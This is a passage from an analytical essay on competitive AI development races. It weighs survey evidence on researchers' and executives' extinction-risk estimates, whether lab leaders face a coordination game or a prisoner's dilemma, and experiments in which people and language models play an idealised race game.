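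Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to race at that speed. The results therefore illustrate how the two forces interact rather than estimate real risks. His hazard externality also covers only the losses that labs impose on one another. Grace's externality includes the deaths of nearly everyone on Earth, so the 65% doesn't show that competition matters more than the externality she describes. Counting those deaths would favor a timeline even longer than 69 months, though counting what customers would gain from better AI might favor a shorter one.

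## Whether the argument describes today's developers

Models of AI races take the players' beliefs and payoffs as given. Grace's argument describes the people now building advanced AI only if they believe the risk is substantial and are building it anyway, either for private benefit or because they expect others to build it. There is fairly strong evidence that many of them believe in the risk, but the evidence about their motives is weak, and much of it is what they say about themselves.

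### What they believe

Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2024 she and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. According to the essayist Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question thus includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

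Worried researchers might be more likely to answer such a survey, and only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. That makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the result. But some respondents were estimating a risk they had hardly considered, and such estimates may have little effect on what they do.

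Another large survey suggests that researchers are less worried about extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and included an open question about what worries them most. The team also wrote a summary for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answered "our survey suggests not". Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. According to Grace, only 4% of those invited took part. Both surveys can be right, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day.

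Most of the researchers in Grace's survey are academics, who don't decide what the companies build. But some company staff give similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" in a video reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). These people chose to speak out, so their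 statements show that some staff hold such views but not how many.

Executives tend to use less precise language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the odds of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10% to 25%. His wording could include disasters short of extinction. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". LeCun, who now runs an AI company, is still not worried, so Grace's argument doesn't apply to him.

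These figures all describe total risk, but Grace's argument depends on Δp. An executive who accepts a total of 20% may think their own company adds nothing to it or even reduces it.

### What they do and the reasons they give

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, which they take to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

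Players in both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in whether a lab would stay stopped once its rivals had stopped. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer fits a coordination game. Amodei's word "enforceable" fits a prisoner's dilemma better, because there each side gains by breaking the agreement. But he may have meant that a lab can't be sure its rivals have really stopped, which can ruin a pause in either game.

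In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* says the tools were for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", so the signatories were not promising to slow down themselves.

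The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the situation behind the letter as a prisoner's dilemma, but Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Tools that let labs check on each other might be enough in a coordination game, while in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would also need penalties. The letter's request was broad enough to cover both the tools and the penalties.

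In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Such access doesn't slow either lab down, though it could make a later promise to slow down easier to believe. Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's proposed limits on speed depended on the whole industry taking part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, though he still opposed a general pause. Legal compulsion is the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma because it works even on a lab that would rather defect.

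On 29 September, between the two proposals, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. One would expect roughly this kind of voluntary deal, with no limit on speed, from companies in a prisoner's dilemma. But companies that are willing to stop together and don't yet trust each other might also sign it as a first step.

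Governments make the same argument about their own rivals. When the labs asked for help in slowing down, the US Treasury answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Treasury treats China's choice as fixed, though an American offer to pause might change it.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies are "overplaying" the coordination problem, and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models in the same month their leaders called for slower progress. OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one, but withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can still use it internally.

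### Private benefit and other motives

There is some direct evidence of private benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic in September 2026. A researcher who resigns can lose a lot of money but barely changes the risk of extinction, since the company can hire someone else. Grace's argument therefore predicts that most worried staff will stay. But staff would also stay if they weren't very worried or thought they could do more good from inside.

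Alexander also retells a *New Yorker* story about Page Hedley, an adviser who in 2017 showed OpenAI's executives how they might avoid an arms race. Hedley remembers the company's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly asking how to raise more money and how to win. This is one person's memory of one executive, but it comes closer to showing a motive than public statements do.

Four other explanations compete with Grace's:

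- **Benefits to everyone.** Developers may think, like Jones's planner, that the gamble is worthwhile for humanity. This could explain why they want advanced AI at all. It is a poorer explanation of the current speed, since leaders who would welcome a joint pause presumably think a slower pace would be better.
- **Being safer than rivals.** Tan's "saviour premium" gives such a developer a reason to race. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, before deciding that neither company was acting responsibly.
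- **A small risk.** Some developers may not expect a catastrophe, or may expect to notice the danger in time. Grace's argument isn't needed to explain why these developers build.
- **Exaggeration.** Companies may talk up the danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors.

Alexander calls the stories about exaggeration "clearly false" and thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, citing Grace's survey and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He adds that company leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in tech, and in 2017 he was talking about getting AI organizations to cooperate.

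This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, though a sincere person can still support rules that happen to help their company. The early dates also make Grace's question harder to avoid, because Amodei founded an AI company years after he began to worry about AI destroying humanity.

The motives predict different behavior, especially if rivals stopped and everyone could check that they had.

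| Reason for building | If rivals verifiably stopped | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit exceeds private loss | Keep building | They slow down when the law makes them pay for the risk |
| A rival will build it anyway | Stop | They stop soon after they see rivals stop |
| Their own system is safer | Slow down to work on safety | They give way to a rival with a better safety record |
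| The benefits to everyone outweigh the risk | Keep building, unless waiting improves the odds | They give up profit but keep building |
| The risk is small | Keep building | They plan for the long term as if no catastrophe were coming |
| They exaggerate the risk | Keep building | Their private estimates are far below their public ones |

No leading lab has yet had to choose whether to keep building after its rivals verifiably stopped, which would be the most informative test. Until then, internal estimates and records of decisions could provide some evidence. All six motives may also be present among the people at a single company.

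### Races between volunteers and between models

Experiments can at least show how people behave in a race whose payoffs are known. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online volunteers, each playing a company, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the points.

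Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time and won had a 30% chance of losing everything they had earned in the game. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would behave more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but they found no significant difference. People's appetite for risk, which was tested separately, didn't predict their choices either, but their rival's last move did. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

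The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of an unsafe choice, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. After a player's own unsafe choice, being further behind was associated with lower estimated odds of another. These results are also exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their planned tests had failed.

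Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people differed from each other more than copies of one model did. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. An eighth model, tested separately, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

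Neither experiment tests Grace's externality, because the setback hits only the player who took the risk. A player's unsafe choices are also just as dangerous when a rival is reckless, so the game leaves out the shrinking Δp in part (b). The game shows how people trade their own safety for a lead. A version in which one player's setback wiped out everyone's earnings, including bystanders', would be much closer to her argument.

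### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's December 2022 list of restrained technologies offers evidence from outside AI. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, though no treaty binds them all, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

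These cases show that a useful technology can go undeveloped for decades, but the incentives were different from those in AI. With the strep A vaccine, the people who stood to gain most were future patients, many of them poor, while the immediate risk fell on volunteers in trials. A regulator could expect blame for a volunteer's death but not for the deaths of people who never got a vaccine. In AI, the companies that gain most also make the decisions, and most of the people at risk have no say.

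Cloning would benefit a few would-be parents, and any harm to the child could appear at birth. Genetic modification might make a country more competitive, as Grace notes, but only after the modified children had grown up. A government that holds back therefore has decades to see what its rivals do, whereas an AI company could lose customers within months.

Grace's list also includes genetic engineering in the 1970s, which is a closer match. Biologists agreed to stop certain experiments because they feared making dangerous organisms, and resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The scientists stood to gain from the work, and an accident could have harmed the public as well as their own laboratories. But they gave up only some months of research, mostly paid for by public grants, and a funder could withdraw the money from anyone who broke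 the rules. AI companies have investors who expect a return, and no funder has that kind of power over all of them.
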